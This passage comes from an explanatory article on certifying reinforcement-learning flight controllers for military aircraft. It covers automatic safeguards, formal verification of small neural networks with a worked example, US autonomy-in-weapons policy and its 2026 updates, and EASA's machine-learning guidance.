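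The system is useful evidence because it takes control of a fighter without anyone's approval at that moment. Its task is unusually well suited to automation because the terrain is fixed and mapped, there is one standard escape manoeuvre, and avoiding the ground almost never conflicts with what the pilot wants. Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's former commandant, told Breaking Defense that the system is an example of autonomy that supports pilots without necessarily replacing them.

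Avoiding other aircraft is harder because they move. The system on most airliners warns the pilots and recommends a manoeuvre, which the pilots then carry out. In a dogfight, the safeguard also has to allow close passes that an airliner would avoid. It must intervene early enough to prevent a collision, but not so early that it stops the agent from fighting effectively. An opponent who knows the safeguard's limits might also exploit them, since an aircraft near a limit has fewer ways to turn.

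### Failures that break no limit

A safeguard enforces only the limits that engineers have specified. The interceptor that chased a false target was flying at a normal altitude, speed and turn rate. An armed aircraft could likewise approach the wrong target without breaking a flight limit. A geofence would help only if the wrong target were outside the permitted area.

Checking what the target is requires separate information. A second detector would help if it made different mistakes from the first, but two detectors that use the same camera might both mistake a bird for a drone. The interceptor team found that human approval has the same weakness if the person sees only that camera's image.

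A safeguard cannot make a poor policy good at its task. It can keep an aircraft from hitting the ground, but the agent may still lose the fight, run out of fuel or reveal its position by using its radar. Engineers could add limits on fuel or radar use, but each added limit makes a conflict between limits more likely. For example, an aircraft flying close to the ground with another aircraft just above it may have no manoeuvre that keeps a safe distance from both.

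### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification tries to prove that a controller meets a requirement for every input in a given range. This is possible in principle because a neural network is a long formula. Take a tiny network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1:

a = max(0, 2x − y)

b = max(0, x − y)

command = a − b

Suppose the command, *a* − *b*, must never exceed 1.5. A quick method works out the range of each part separately and finds that *a* is between 0 and 2 and *b* is between 0 and 1, so the command must be between −1 and 2. This doesn't prove the requirement, because the method gets the upper limit of 2 by combining the largest *a* with the smallest *b*, which never occur together.

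Considering two cases gives the exact answer. If *x* is at least as large as *y*, the command equals *x*. If *x* is smaller than *y*, *b* is 0 and *a* is no larger than *x*. The command therefore never exceeds 1, so the requirement holds.

Checking every case is difficult because each unit can double their number. The Delft racing network has 192 units, so if they work like the two above, there could be up to 2¹⁹² cases, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Verification programs use quick range estimates to rule out most of them and split only the rest.

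Formal verification works for some small controllers. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. Each of its networks has five inputs and 300 units. Researchers proved, for instance, that most of these networks never give the all-clear when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. The Delft and Swift racing policies are similar in size. For large image networks, verification programs can usually prove only narrower properties, such as that tiny changes to one particular image won't alter the result.

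To prove that a whole flight will be safe, and not just one command, a verification program has to combine the network with equations for the vehicle and track every state the vehicle could reach. Small overestimates of the range of possible states compound. If each step widened the calculated range by an extra 2%, then at 50 decisions a second it would be 2.7 times its true width after one second and about 20,000 times after ten. Better methods slow this growth, but proofs remain easiest for small networks, short periods and simple requirements.

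A proof about a whole flight also depends on the model of the vehicle, so it can be valid for the model but slightly wrong about the aircraft. The proof behind Guardrails treats the aircraft as a single point with no wind and an angle of attack of zero. In that model, a command capped at 4 g can't produce more than 4 g. On the real jet, it produced slightly more because the controls respond in a more complicated way than the equations describe. The team could correct this with a wider margin or a better model.

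Perception is harder to verify because its requirements are hard to state precisely. "Stay above 5,700 metres" is easy to write as a formula, but "follow the enemy aircraft and never a civilian one" would require a mathematical description of every image in which either might appear.

### Military rules

The main US policy on weapon autonomy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed it as the latest version in March 2026. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This wording is open to interpretation, as is that of comparable British and NATO policies. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes those policies as calling for "appropriate human oversight" and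 "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

Covered weapons need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding, according to Breaking Defense. The deputy secretary of defense can waive either review for an urgent military need. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help programmes through the process, but no major new restrictions.

The reviews cover weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, regardless of how their software learned to fly. A hand-written program that picked its own targets could need review, while an RL policy that only flew the aircraft, with a person approving each shot, might not. A weapon could therefore comply with the directive even if no one had settled how to certify its flight controller.

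Outsiders can't learn much from past reviews either. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process, so it is unclear what failure rate reviewers accept or how many tests they expect.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, followed by annual reviews (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The directive previously had no fixed revision schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

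The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI used in national security. It defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", while its definition of robustness also includes performance outside the conditions a system was designed for. A long record of successful planned flights is evidence of reliability but may provide almost no evidence of robustness. Whether the methods require separate evidence for each could matter more than the definitions.

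In a letter that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the 90-day deadline allowed enough analysis and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that foreign adversaries might cause accidents by manipulating systems that the military had fielded too quickly. The experiments with adversarial policies and false sensor readings make that a reasonable concern, although they did not test fielded weapons.

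A Senate committee also approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the human-judgment requirement and the review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Operators would need a way to intervene or stop the system, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", a much more demanding standard than success against a fixed set of opponents. But the Pentagon had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

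The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help with the statistical problem, because near misses are usually more common than accidents and provide evidence sooner. It might also show how often automatic safeguards were triggered, which the published accounts of the X-62A dogfights omit. Liang reports that the House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and that it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

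### Civil aviation and RL

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing a general framework for machine learning in civil aviation. Its current guidance, "Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications", covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them as a team (Level 2). An agent that flew an uncrewed aircraft on its own would probably go beyond both levels. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, the agency published this version in March 2024 and plans another with a wider technical scope.

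In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this work into formal guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the agency wants a foundation that can adapt as the technology changes. The proposal covers supervised learning from labelled examples and unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in unlabelled data. It leaves RL for a later extension, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

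RL probably needs separate treatment because of where its training data come from. A regulator can check whether a set of labelled runway images includes enough rain or darkness. An RL policy produces its own data by acting in a simulator, so the regulator would also have to examine the simulator, the reward function and the opponents. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, engineers can test the network like any other. A controller that keeps learning in flight, like the one on the Cessna Citation, is even harder to approve because the version in the air may never have been tested.

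EASA's work does not apply directly to combat aircraft, which military authorities approve, but those authorities have had the same difficulty. Kohler reports that machine learning had been "historically prohibited" because of high risk and a lack of independent control. The X-62A's safety pilots provided that control, which made test flights possible. In 2024, however, Valpiani told Breaking Defense that there was not yet a pathway to certify an aircraft to fly under machine-learning control.

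No such pathway for RL controllers appears to have become public since then. In July 2026, DARPA described the VENOM F-16 flights as "human-on-the-loop" testing, meaning a person supervises the agent, and did not mention certification. An uncrewed jet would need either an automatic safeguard to replace the safety pilot or a remote operator whose connection withstands enemy jamming.
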